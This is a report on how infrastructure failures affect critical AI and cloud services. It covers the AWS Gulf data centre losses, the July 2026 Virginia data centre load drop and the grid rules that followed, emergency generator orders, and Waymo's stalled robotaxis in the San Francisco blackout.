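404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported around 60 affected services early on, and AWS eventually listed more than 100 in the UAE alone. They included Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from various developers, and SageMaker, which customers use to build and run their own. The Bahrain list also included Amazon's speech-to-text service. An emergency call centre relying on that service there would have needed a backup elsewhere to keep transcribing calls.

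Christian describes disruption mainly to banking and everyday apps. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank reported significant outages, as did the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan. Careem, a ride-hailing and food-delivery app with millions of users, also went down. It restored its services by moving them overnight to other AWS regions, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

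AWS's recovery took much longer than it first expected. It estimated several hours on 1 March, at least a day on 2 March, and several months by 30 April. Tech Newsday reported that fire-suppression water had flooded equipment, that cooling systems had failed, and that AWS had waived about $150 million in charges for March alone. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in the first UAE zone. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the Bahrain region was effectively offline. In mid-November, more than eight months after the strikes, AWS still listed both regions as disrupted.

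AWS's Bahrain region lost a second availability zone in April. The damage exceeded what AWS had designed its multi-zone services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), and data held only in that region is permanently lost. Most customers had already left, because AWS had been urging them to move since the first strike.

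### How far one hazard reaches

In both cases, the backups protected against faults confined to one building, but the hazard reached farther than the distance between the sites. The London sites were two miles apart and were lost in the same heat wave. In the Gulf, a separation of up to 100 km was not enough to protect the backups in a war. Even a UAE customer with a backup in Bahrain, nearly 500 km from Dubai, would have found both regions damaged on the same morning.

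Distance alone is therefore a poor guide to whether one event can disable both sites. For heat, a small difference in temperature may be enough to keep one of them running. The cooling at Guy's kept working at 38°C in 2019 and failed at 40°C in 2022. A similar site in Scotland, where temperatures peaked at about 35°C that day, would probably have kept running. This threshold also means that an analyst could not have estimated the beta factor for a 40°C day from records of 37°C days, when both sites worked.

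Slow repairs also make it more likely that backup sites will be down together. The UAE losses, which Christian calls simultaneous, were about 17 hours apart according to AWS's log, and in Bahrain the gap was weeks. The outages overlapped because AWS could not repair the first site before it lost the second. Suppose that in a war each of two sites has a 1% chance per day of a disabling hit, independently of the other. If repairs take a day, the probability that both are down on a given day is about 0.01², or one in 10,000. If the daily risk is the same but nobody can repair them for 90 days, the probability that both are down by the end of that time is (1 − 0.99⁹⁰)² ≈ 35%.

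When repairs are slow, a service that has failed over to its last working site stays at risk until it has a new backup. AWS's customers in Bahrain had several weeks to create one, and most did. The hospitals had four days between the red warning and the failure, which was too little time to build a third data centre but enough to test the hoses at both sites. The trust now recommends such dry runs before extreme weather, and for all critical equipment, even if it has never caused trouble.

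### The price of distance

A backup hundreds or thousands of kilometres away is slower to reach. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a message and its reply take about 1 millisecond between zones 100 km apart. Between Dubai and Frankfurt, nearly 5,000 km apart, they take at least 50 milliseconds, and longer in practice because cables do not run straight. If a database makes 20 changes in a row and waits for the other copy to confirm each one, the total wait is about 20 milliseconds between the zones and at least one second between Dubai and Frankfurt.

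Operators can avoid that wait by copying data afterwards, but then they lose any changes that have not reached the backup when the main site fails. With a nightly backup, as at Guy's and St Thomas', they can lose up to a day's work. Copying every few seconds loses much less, but it needs a permanent network connection and more storage.

AI models are easier to back up at a distance than the patient records and messages they work on, which change all the time. A model's weights usually stay the same from one request to the next, so the distant copy needs updating only when the provider releases a new version. If the model takes a second to transcribe a caller's sentence, another 50 milliseconds to reach a distant site hardly matters.

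Backup in a distant region also costs more. In the example above, three zones with a capacity of 50 units each provide 150 units for a load of 100. A second region that could carry the whole load would add at least 100 units, raising total capacity by at least two-thirds. Storing only the data there and renting servers in an emergency is cheaper, but customers may have to wait for servers, as AWS warned after losing a single UAE zone. The wait would probably be longer for AI services, because the chips that run large models are scarcer than ordinary servers.

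Christian suggests that large firms could keep their main systems with AWS in the Middle East and their emergency backup with Microsoft or Google in Europe. This would also protect them from a fault that affected AWS everywhere. A second provider in the same city would protect them less, as the London outages at Google and Oracle show.

Government agencies, banks and healthcare providers in the Gulf often have to keep their data within national borders, which rules out a distant backup. According to Christian, those that could not legally move to a working region abroad had to endure the outage. He expects that governments may eventually allow foreign backups. Until then, these organisations have to choose between the risk of losing their data in an attack and the risk of a fine. A hospital that sends recordings of patients to an AI model abroad could face the same problem even if it stores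 nothing there.

These rules are harsher on smaller countries. A British hospital can keep its data in the country and still have a backup several hundred kilometres away in a cooler climate. Bahrain's main island is only about 50 km long, so a domestic backup would almost certainly be within reach of the same attack. The alternative is to make the sites harder to destroy. The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. These could protect against drones, but they would still need outside power and a way to remove heat.

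## The Virginia data centre disconnection of July 2026

Large data centres have batteries and generators in case they lose outside power. On 22 July 2026, data centres in northern Virginia moved about 3,800 MW of demand, roughly the output of four nuclear reactors, to these backups within 90 seconds. They did so after a single power line failed, although the grid's protective equipment had isolated the line correctly and the grid itself had not failed. PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, had never experienced a bigger event of this kind. PJM's account covers data centres in general, not AI in particular.

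### Ninety seconds in Ashburn

The most detailed record is *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a set of slides from PJM and the local utility, Dominion Energy. Dominion marked its findings as preliminary and planned to complete a formal root-cause analysis in September.

At 7:56 a.m., one wire of a 230 kV line pulled out of the metal sleeve that anchored it near a substation. The sleeve had apparently overheated because of badly tightened bolts. This caused a short circuit, or fault, which lowers the voltage across the surrounding area for as long as it lasts. Circuit breakers disconnected the line within two to three cycles of the alternating current, or 33 to 50 milliseconds.

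The breakers then reconnected the line automatically. This is normal practice, because many faults, such as those from lightning, disappear once the current stops. This fault was permanent, so every reconnection caused another short circuit and dip. The line faulted six times in 81 seconds before the breakers locked it out.

Data centres drawing 2,970 MW left the grid 24 seconds after the first fault, and others drawing 1,099 MW followed about a minute later. PJM attributes the second wave to the high voltage caused by the loss of the first 2,970 MW. If so, the first wave had a common cause and the second was a cascade. But the line's last two faults came only 10 to 15 seconds before the second wave, so they may have contributed too.

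The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, more than the total of about 3,800 MW that both companies give. PJM's overall load fell by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, but it reached the lower figure almost a minute before the second wave in Dominion's timeline. The total is therefore more certain than the split between the waves.

### What the surplus did to the grid

Power stations cannot cut their output the instant demand disappears. For the first few seconds, the surplus energy speeds up their generators, which raises the grid's frequency above its normal 60 Hz. On 22 July it peaked at 60.092 Hz. The rise was small partly because PJM belongs to a much larger grid covering most of eastern North America. Within 30 seconds, PJM's exports to its neighbours grew by about 3,200 MW. PJM also ordered power stations to generate less, and brought the imbalance back within its limit in about nine minutes,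 compared with the 30 minutes the rules allow.

The loss of load also raised voltage. Heavily loaded lines pull voltage down, so utilities connect devices called capacitor banks to hold it up. When much of the load disappears, these devices push voltage too high. Some capacitor banks in Virginia disconnected automatically, and Dominion's operators took further action to lower the voltage. McLaughlin reported for Reuters that people in northern Virginia noticed flickering lights and noises from their refrigerators, and that one company's sensors recorded voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago.

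The data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes. Reconnection can also disrupt the grid, because thousands of megawatts of demand returning at once would leave it short of power until generators caught up.

### Why so many buildings left together

An uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, sits between the grid and the servers and measures the incoming voltage. If the voltage falls below a set level, the UPS switches the servers to batteries within a fraction of a cycle. The batteries can cover a brief dip or run the servers until diesel generators start. Most battery systems reconnect to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. Some data centres instead use a flywheel connected to a diesel engine, and staff typically have to reconnect these to the grid by hand.

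Many data centres also count voltage dips. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, learned this when it investigated a loss of about 1,500 MW of load in the same part of Virginia on 10 July 2024. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes a typical scheme, which moves a data centre to backup power after three dips within a minute and keeps it there until someone reconnects it manually. This is a sensible precaution for a single building, because repeated dips may precede a longer outage.

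The line that failed in 2024 went through almost exactly the same sequence of faults as the one in 2026.

| Seconds after first fault | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First fault | First fault |
| Less than 1 | Second fault | Second fault |
| 16 | Third fault; about 1,260 MW leaves | Third fault |
| 21 | Fourth fault | Fourth fault |
| 24 | | 2,970 MW leaves |
| 76 | Fifth fault | Fifth fault |
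| 81–82 | Sixth fault | Sixth fault |
| 91 | | 1,099 MW leaves |

NERC concluded that the counting scheme caused most of the 2024 loss. The timing in 2026 fits the same explanation, since the first wave disconnected soon after the third dip. However, PJM says only that the transfer was "likely due to voltage ride-through performance". Ride-through is equipment's ability to stay connected to the grid during a brief voltage or frequency disturbance.

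Each uninterruptible power supply (UPS) acts on its own measurement, but a voltage dip reaches every building in the area almost instantly, so units with similar settings respond in the same way. In *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), a commentary in POWER Magazine, Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services engineer writing in a personal capacity, blames designs that companies copied from one campus to the next. In common-cause failure analysis, the shared design is a coupling factor. Data centre engineers also had little reason to choose less sensitive settings, because switching to batteries costs a site almost nothing, while losing power to a rack of servers can be very expensive.

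The coupling appears strong. Dominion puts the combined maximum load of the two main data centre clusters, in Loudoun and Prince William counties, at about 6,400 MW. The load that disconnected on 22 July equalled about 60% of that.

### Similar losses elsewhere

PJM also lost about 1,500 MW in Dominion's area on 17 February 2025. That year NERC counted two cases in which data centres took more than 1,000 MW off the grid, and many above 100 MW, according to the POWER Magazine commentary.

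Texas has had the problem for longer. In December 2022, a transformer failed in West Texas and nearly 400 cryptocurrency miners, data centres and oil and gas facilities disconnected. That left a surplus of nearly 1,700 MW, about 5% of the grid's demand, and forced 112 MW of generation to shut down. The Miami Herald's *Texas grid flags risks as data centers, crypto sites fail voltage tests* reports at least 26 events since 2023 in which data centres or miners dropped off the grid during a disturbance. In simulations, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, found four groups of large users that could each drop more than 5,000 MW after certain faults. A loss of that size would be more dangerous in Texas than in Virginia, because the Texas grid is smaller and has only weak links for exporting a surplus.

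### Whether the protection worked

There is a fairly strong case that the systems worked as intended. The breakers isolated the fault, PJM reported no significant effect on reliability, and the data centres had backup power ready. Savalia writes that in a normal transfer a facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction", and describes the July event as thousands of small successes.

That is how the equipment should work, though, and the commentary includes no server data from that day. The slides from PJM and Dominion cover load, voltage and frequency on the grid, not computing services. An outage at a cloud or AI company that morning could have been a coincidence. The best evidence would be the data centres' power and server logs, which could show whether any backup failed and which services then stopped.

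Even if every server kept running, thousands of megawatts of computing were relying on backup power, their last layer of protection, at the same time. Cloud companies have several availability zones in northern Virginia, so a customer with copies of a service in two of them could have had both on backup power. If each site's generators have a 1% chance of failing when needed, the nuclear regulator's beta of 0.05 for diesel generators implies that both sites would lose power in about one such event in 1,700. The risk in any single event is small, but the cumulative risk grows with every fault that sends both sites to backup.

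A larger loss could also damage the grid. Frequency was not close to a dangerous level in July, but voltage is harder to manage because the surplus power is concentrated in one area. If voltage rises far enough, generators disconnect to prevent damage, which can turn the surplus into a shortage. Rising voltage disconnected one generator after another in the Iberian blackout of April 2025. A similar blackout in Virginia would leave hospitals and emergency call centres on their own generators while the data centres running their AI services were also on backup power.

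Data centres can help a grid that is short of power by switching to generators, which is the purpose of emergency orders to run the generators. On 22 July the grid was not short of power, and nobody had asked the data centres to disconnect. The American Public Power Association reported that David Souder, who heads PJM's system operations, called this kind of operation "unsustainable".

### NERC's alert

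NERC had issued its highest level of alert about computing loads on 4 May, eleven weeks before the Virginia event. An earlier alert had shown that grid companies generally lacked adequate methods for dealing with these loads. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) asks them to take seven "essential actions":

1. Collect data on each site's size, UPS settings, protective devices and speed of reconnection, and use them to model how the site will behave.
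2. Study how much computing load each area can support, and which faults could make too much of it disappear.
3. Review a site again if it grows, changes its settings or takes on a very different use, such as AI training instead of cryptocurrency mining.
4. Test new sites, if possible with the voltage 10% above and 10% below normal while the computers are running.
5. Make changes on the grid side so that correctly cleared faults do not cut off computing loads, and work with customers to improve their ride-through.
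6. Install recorders that capture what each site does during a disturbance.
7. Set up direct communication and joint operating procedures with data centres.

The grid companies had to report on their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise them for failing to take the actions. The alert does not apply to data centres, which control the settings that mattered in July. The fifth action comes closest to addressing the problem, but its firm requirement to prevent losses excludes those that customers initiate themselves. For these, grid companies need only coordinate with customers "where possible".

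### Binding rules

NERC is drafting binding standards, but the first ones will not require ride-through. On 16 July, six days before the Virginia event, the federal energy regulator, FERC (2026), ordered NERC to submit standards for computing loads by the end of the year and a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027. NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) lists three new draft standards, covering grid connection and modelling data, operational data and communications, and protection and monitoring. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the drafts passed their final industry ballot in October. They would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. NERC's criteria in May had started at 20 MW and 60 kV, so the higher threshold leaves out some medium-sized data centres.

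NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's minimum ride-through requirements should follow in 2027. A NERC working group has recommended the Texas rules as a baseline for them (Henry, 2026, *Large Load Risk*).

PJM has moved faster on ride-through. Its *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), dated 1 September, sets out how long a data centre of 50 MW or more would have to stay connected at each voltage. PJM could still revise these terms before the November filing.

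| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | Indefinitely |
| 80% to just under 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to just under 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

Under the draft, data centres could draw less power during a deep dip, but would have to return to at least 90% of their previous demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering. In the 2024 event, voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for at most 66 milliseconds at a time, so the draft would have required data centres to ride through all six dips. It would also ban data centres from switching to backup power just because they had counted a certain number of dips. A site whose equipment makes counting necessary would have to tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds, which is just enough to cover the 2024 and 2026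 sequences.

The hardest question is what to do about existing data centres, which caused the July event. PJM's draft would give them until 1 November 2027 to comply, or a year after they begin operating if that is later. The Texas rules, in force since August, exempt many sites that were already running or had signed connection agreements by mid-November 2025, according to *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026). An exemption saves owners the expense of complying but leaves the sensitive settings in place.

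Savalia supports ride-through but warns that it lets disturbances reach further into a building than current designs permit. Some sites need only new settings, while others need new firmware or design changes that take several years. PJM's one-year deadline may therefore be unrealistic for some existing sites, and according to the draft, PJM is exploring extensions.

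## Emergency orders to take data centres off the grid

When data centres left Virginia's grid on 22 July 2026, the grid had spare power. Three weeks earlier, it had been so short of power that PJM nearly ordered data centres in the same area to switch to their own generators. A federal emergency order allowed PJM to do this, and the US Department of Energy issued many similar orders that year. These orders apply to data centres whether or not they run AI.

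### From a first alert to load shedding

A grid operator keeps some capacity in reserve in case a power station fails. When a shortage threatens that reserve, the operator works through a list of measures, and three levels of Energy Emergency Alert show how far it has got. Hanson (2026) describes the levels in *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors*. At level 1, the operator has committed all available resources and is worried about its reserves. At level 2, it can no longer meet its expected needs, but it still has the minimum reserve and has not cut off any customers. At level 3, it is cutting off customers or is about to.

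PJM (2026) set out where data centres come in this sequence in a draft revision of its emergency manual:

1. The day before an expected shortage, PJM declares level 1 and tells the Energy Department that it may need an emergency order.
2. On the day, it calls on customers who have agreed to use less power in return for payment, appeals to the public to save electricity, and declares level 2.
3. It calls on every other resource it has.
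4. It warns data centres that they may have to switch to their generators.
5. It orders them to switch within 15 minutes, and warns utilities to prepare for load shedding.
6. It lowers the voltage slightly, which reduces demand, and then sheds load.

PJM leaves the voltage cut until late because it counts it as part of its reserve. It would also call on all the data centres in the zone that is short of power before turning to other zones. This makes sense for the grid, but it means neighbouring data centres, which may back each other up, would probably switch to generators at the same time.

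### The federal orders of 2026

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy order almost any temporary change to how the grid operates. The Secretary can use this power in an emergency arising from a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026), orders between 2000 and 2024 either required power stations to run or connected the Texas grid to its neighbours. In January 2026, as Winter Storm Fern approached, Secretary Chris Wright told grid operators that he would also order customers' backup generators to run.

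| Grid operator | Order in force, 2026 | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT (Texas) | From 24 January | Winter storm |
| PJM | 26 January to 2 February | Winter storm |
| Duke Energy (the Carolinas) | From 26 January | Winter storm |
| PJM | 18 to 20 May | Early heat |
| PJM | 30 June to 7 July | Heat |
| PJM | 14 to 21 July | Heat |
| Southwest Power Pool (central states) | 20 to 21 July | Heat |
| Southwest Power Pool | 26 July to 10 August | Heat |

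The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists five more for PJM and Duke in September and October.

A power shortage can occur without record demand. In his *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026), Bryson, a PJM vice president, forecast a peak of only about 135,000 MW for 18 May. But 40,400 MW of generation would be out of service, much of it for maintenance before the summer, and PJM expected to have less than 5,800 MW in reserve. Bryson also asked for explicit permission for utilities to disconnect data centres, so that the centres' own generators would take over automatically.

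The orders make backup generators a last resort. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06* (2026), which covered PJM in January, allows their use only during a level 3 alert or just before one. It exempts any generator "serving a critical reliability or backup need", such as those at hospitals, 911 call centres, first responders, air traffic control, defence sites, water works and gas facilities. The Texas order has the same list, according to Click2Houston's *U.S. Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources* (2026), and so do the later orders for PJM and Duke.

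In September, a federal appeals court struck down an order that had delayed the closure of a coal plant in Michigan. It held that section 202(c) covers only risks to the grid that need an immediate response from the department. A heat wave forecast for tomorrow fits that description much better than a planned closure, so the ruling probably does not threaten the backup generator orders.

Florida used this emergency power on 2 February, when more than 100 local entities ran about 300 MW of backup generation, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts & Saved American Lives During Winter Storms*. Hundreds of Publix supermarkets also ran their generators during the storm. This shows that utilities can organise such a switch at short notice, but switching supermarkets is a much easier test than switching data centres.

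### The evening of 2 July

PJM came closest to using its authority on 2 July. Demand peaked at 162,713 MW at 17:55, according to *June Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026). Without the demand reductions, the peak would have been 168,158 MW, above the 2006 record of 165,563 MW. Breakdowns had also taken more than 18,000 MW of generation offline, compared with a seasonal norm of 12,800 MW.

PJM had been calling in paid reductions all afternoon. *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026) shows that PJM gave the first notice at 11:30, for reductions from 13:30. At 16:15 and 17:15 it added customers who could respond within half an hour. At 17:30 it began calling on the last group, customers whose permits allow them to run their own generators only at level 2. The reductions ended at 21:30.

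PJM called for about 6,100 MW of reductions in total, which is the amount the companies that manage these customers expected to deliver. The difference between the two peaks is smaller, about 5,400 MW.

The grid remained strained after demand peaked because solar output fell towards sunset. Demand minus wind and solar output rose from 148,990 MW at the peak to 153,498 MW later. Limits on power lines into the zones around Baltimore, Washington and northern Virginia made the shortage worse there. That evening PJM warned data centres in these zones to be ready to switch to generators within 15 minutes.

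PJM did not use its authority to order the switch, but the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026), which extended that authority the next day, says conditions had "nearly compelled" it to. PJM (2026) logged two such warnings in July. In *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders*, Hoplamazian reports that when the Southwest Power Pool received its order of 26 July, both it and PJM said they had not yet used their authority.

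### Permanent rules in Texas and PJM

Texas has written a similar priority into state law. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, applies to data centres and other large users that need 75 MW or more. Those connecting from January 2026 must install equipment that lets the utility disconnect them during load shedding, Utility Dive reported. The law exempts critical users, and the compulsory cuts do not apply to sites already connected. It also creates a voluntary programme in which large users bid to be paid for using less power or running their generators, with at least 24 hours' notice.

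The state's utility commission has finished the rules for one group, new data centres that share a grid connection with an existing power station. These data centres must be able to stop drawing power within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction. They receive no compensation for doing so and cannot join paid programmes. The first dispute over how to apply the rules concerned a planned 260 MW AI data centre, which Google is helping to develop, and a neighbouring site of similar size. Both share a connection with a 265.5 MW wind farm.

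The developers argued that they should not have to give up twice the wind farm's capacity, and that fast shutdowns could damage servers and destroy data. The commission rejected both arguments in July 2026, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026). It treated server damage as a commercial risk the developers had accepted in return for a faster connection. In August, Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres waiting to connect, which delayed the next round of grid studies but did not change the rules.

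PJM wants to base priority on whether a new user brings its own supply. It has proposed an Interim Resource Adequacy Service for large users that neither build nor contract for new capacity and are not covered by PJM's emergency purchase of capacity. PJM could have these users' power cut during shortages, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*. PJM would tell each zone how much load to drop, and states and local utilities would decide which customers lose power. PJM also wants a registry of where large users are and what supply they have brought.

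The Southwest Power Pool has approval to connect large users early if they accept power cuts in emergencies, according to Certrec's *FERC Approves SPP Non-Firm, Large-Load Transmission Service*.

### Which computing is critical

All these rules prioritise buildings or customers, not the services that run on their computers. If an emergency call centre relies on a cloud-based AI model, its own generator is exempt from the federal orders, but the data centre that runs the model probably isn't, because the utility sees it only as a large user with generators.

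Under the exemption's wording, a data centre could argue that its generators serve a critical need because it runs dispatch software. PJM said in January that such cases call for a "fact-specific analysis". Nobody could do that analysis in 15 minutes, and it would be difficult even with months to prepare. A company that rents out server halls may not know what its tenants run. A cloud company may run a dispatch service, an online shop and a video game on the same machines, and move them to other machines during the day.

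Generators supply a whole hall or building, so exempting the dispatch service also exempts everything else they supply. If a little critical work exempted a whole site, most large cloud sites could probably qualify, and PJM would have few left to call on.

Utilities already struggle to decide which ordinary buildings are critical. The Florida utility Lakeland Electric asked for permission to run city generators at "water, wastewater, and other non-essential municipal facilities", according to the Department of Energy's order (2026), but the orders for Texas and PJM list water and wastewater plants as critical. An incomplete list can also worsen a shortage. In February 2021, Texas utilities cut power to gas facilities that nobody had registered as critical, which left power stations with even less fuel.

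Under PJM's proposed rule, a new data centre that trains models and has brought its own power supply would stay connected, while one that runs hospital software and has brought none could lose grid power. States and local utilities could avoid this by cutting power to critical computing last, but they would first have to find out where it is.

### Whether generators would keep the services running

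A data centre can keep working off the grid if it has backup generators. Compass, which builds and runs data centres, supported the January orders and said it could take its sites off the grid entirely. Its generators run on a renewable substitute for diesel. The Virginia event that Wharton described suggests many sites can at least switch to backup power.

An ordered switch should also be safer than a sudden one, because staff have time to start and check the generators before disconnecting the site. If a generator then fails, the grid is still running and the utility may be able to reconnect the site, although this would add demand when the grid is already under strain.

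It is much less clear how often the generators would fail. The department's orders give no failure rates, and Utility Dive reported that in January PJM was still working out who had backup generation and how fast they could switch to it. The department put the backup generation available nationwide at more than 35 GW, but the research firm Capstone found only about 9 GW in federal data, some of it already in paid demand reduction programmes. By 17:30 on 2 July, PJM had called on the generators in its own programmes, so it could not have counted on them again that evening.

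Even with reliable generators, some data centres would probably lose power if enough of them switched to backup at once. Suppose PJM orders 40 data centres onto backup power, and each has a 1% chance of losing power when it switches. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least one loses power is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%. A shared cause, such as contaminated fuel from one supplier, could make several fail together.

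A generator is also more likely to fail the longer it runs. One that breaks down on average once in 1,500 hours of running has about a 0.5% chance of failing during an eight-hour emergency like the one on 2 July, and about an 8% chance over five days of a winter storm. Data centres usually have spare generators to cover single breakdowns, but repairs may take longer in a storm.

Long storms also make fuel a problem. A large diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a 100 MW data centre needs about 600,000 litres a day, or 20 tanker loads. Data centres totalling 3,000 MW would need 600 loads a day. Many sites store enough fuel for a day or two, which is ample for a hot evening. After that they depend on deliveries, perhaps over icy roads, and compete for fuel and drivers with hospitals and mobile masts also running on generators.

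Generators are therefore a fairly good answer for a few hours of extreme heat and a weaker one for a long winter storm.

### Moving the work to another region

A cloud company could also move critical work out of the affected area before it switches to generators. This works well if the shortage is local, but the federal orders show that shortages often affected several regions at once. Texas, PJM and Duke Energy were all under backup generator orders on 26 and 27 January. PJM and the Southwest Power Pool, which together operate in 30 states, were under them on 20 and 21 July. Moving a hospital's software from Virginia to Texas during the January orders would still have left it in an area with a grid emergency.

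An order in force shows only that the operator expected trouble. Neighbouring grids also do not always run short of power at the same time. During the heat wave in early July, PJM cut some of its exports to its western neighbour, MISO, and for a time imported more power than it exported. In the mid-July heat wave, PJM sent MISO a steady 6 GW.

Computing capacity is a separate constraint, and cloud companies do not generally publish how much spare capacity they keep in each region. After a single zone failed in the UAE, some AWS customers had to wait for servers, which suggests that spare capacity can run out quickly. Moving work also moves its electricity demand. If 1,000 MW of computing moved from PJM to a region that was also hot, that region would need another 1,000 MW on the same evening.

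Moving only the critical services would take far less capacity. Sepsis alerts and call transcription for a whole state probably need a small fraction of the computing power in a large AI data centre, and a company could make room for them by pausing model training elsewhere. The company would have to know in advance which services are critical, the same information that the exemptions lack.

### If homes lose power instead

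If PJM spared the data centres, it would have to cut power elsewhere, probably mostly to homes. Fortune (2026) reported that more than a million people were losing power in the January storm while nearby data centres kept drawing it. Switching off a data centre helps homes when the whole grid is short of power, but not when ice has brought down their local lines. The grid was short in Texas in February 2021, when utilities cut off millions of customers. In its January order for PJM, the Energy Department attributes more than 200 deaths to the Texas storm.

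If an air-conditioned home uses 3 kW on a hot evening, 100 MW can supply about 33,000 homes. The choice is then between cutting off those homes, few of which have generators, and taking one data centre off the grid, with perhaps a 1% risk that it loses power. Some residents may rely on electric medical equipment, and many could be in danger without cooling. The data centre should therefore be disconnected first, unless it runs a service that many lives depend on and that has no fallback.

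This is a strong argument for the order in which PJM would cut power, but it does not help a dispatcher whose screen goes blank. Under its procedure, PJM warns the owners of the power lines, who alert local utilities, who alert the data centres. The procedure has no step for warning the hospitals and call centres whose software runs there. They could follow PJM's public emergency postings, but they would need to know which data centres their AI suppliers were using that day. With even 15 minutes' notice, a call centre could bring in more staff and get out the printed protocol.

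## Driverless taxis in the San Francisco blackout

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had too few remote workers during a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Its cars drive themselves but sometimes request a remote worker's confirmation of a decision, and that evening requests came in faster than the workers could answer them. The AI was still running, but cars stood at junctions across the city waiting for a reply. A call centre that loses its AI can face the same shortage if it doesn't have enough people to take over.

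### From the substation fire to the restart

A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in San Francisco. The outage began at 13:09 and peaked about two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that it also disrupted mobile networks and rail services.

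Most of the times given below come from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one by Waymo (2026) and the other SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also represents the views of the city's fire, police and emergency departments. The mayor's text message comes from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), and the time of the public announcement comes from Mission Local (2025).

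| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:09 | The outage begins |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for remote confirmation rise far above normal |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a stalled Waymo on the way |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue |
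| 17:46 | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a fire truck blocked on Grant Avenue |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| Soon after 19:00 | Waymo announces the suspension |
| Next afternoon | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Suspending the service stopped new trips but did not clear the streets. Cars already out had to park or cross more junctions without working traffic lights to reach a depot. Reports to the city about stuck cars peaked between 18:00 and 20:00, after the suspension.

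### Effects on emergency services

Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 23:00. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops had causes other than the blackout, such as ordinary congestion. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, not cars. KQED also reports that, by Waymo's count, the company's roadside crews or tow trucks had to collect 62 cars.

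The fire department recorded three cases in which a Waymo hindered its work: the cars at the substation and on Grant Avenue, and the one that stopped the ambulance. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA does not report what happened to the patient, so any harm from the delay is undocumented.

The city's 911 dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total, and spent most of that time on hold. One call took 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the public made 3,978 calls to 911, about 40% more than on an average day, though the large majority did not involve driverless cars.

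The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of them involved blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA believes this is an undercount because staff were too busy to file reports, but it says it often cannot separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders had to move, while the city has records of at least four.

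The hotline had also failed on 8 June 2025, during an earlier activation of the city's emergency centre, when dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without an effective response. The mayor had to text Waymo that time too.

### How the backlog formed

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that a car may also request a "confirmation check" before it crosses. A remote worker looks at the situation and advises the car but does not steer it. Waymo introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

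Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and had little trouble for the first few hours. Their requests for checks then surged at about 17:00. A Waymo manager later told city supervisors that more cars sent requests as the blackout continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The sun had set a few minutes before 17:00, and darkness may have lowered the cars' confidence, but Waymo does not mention this in its filing.

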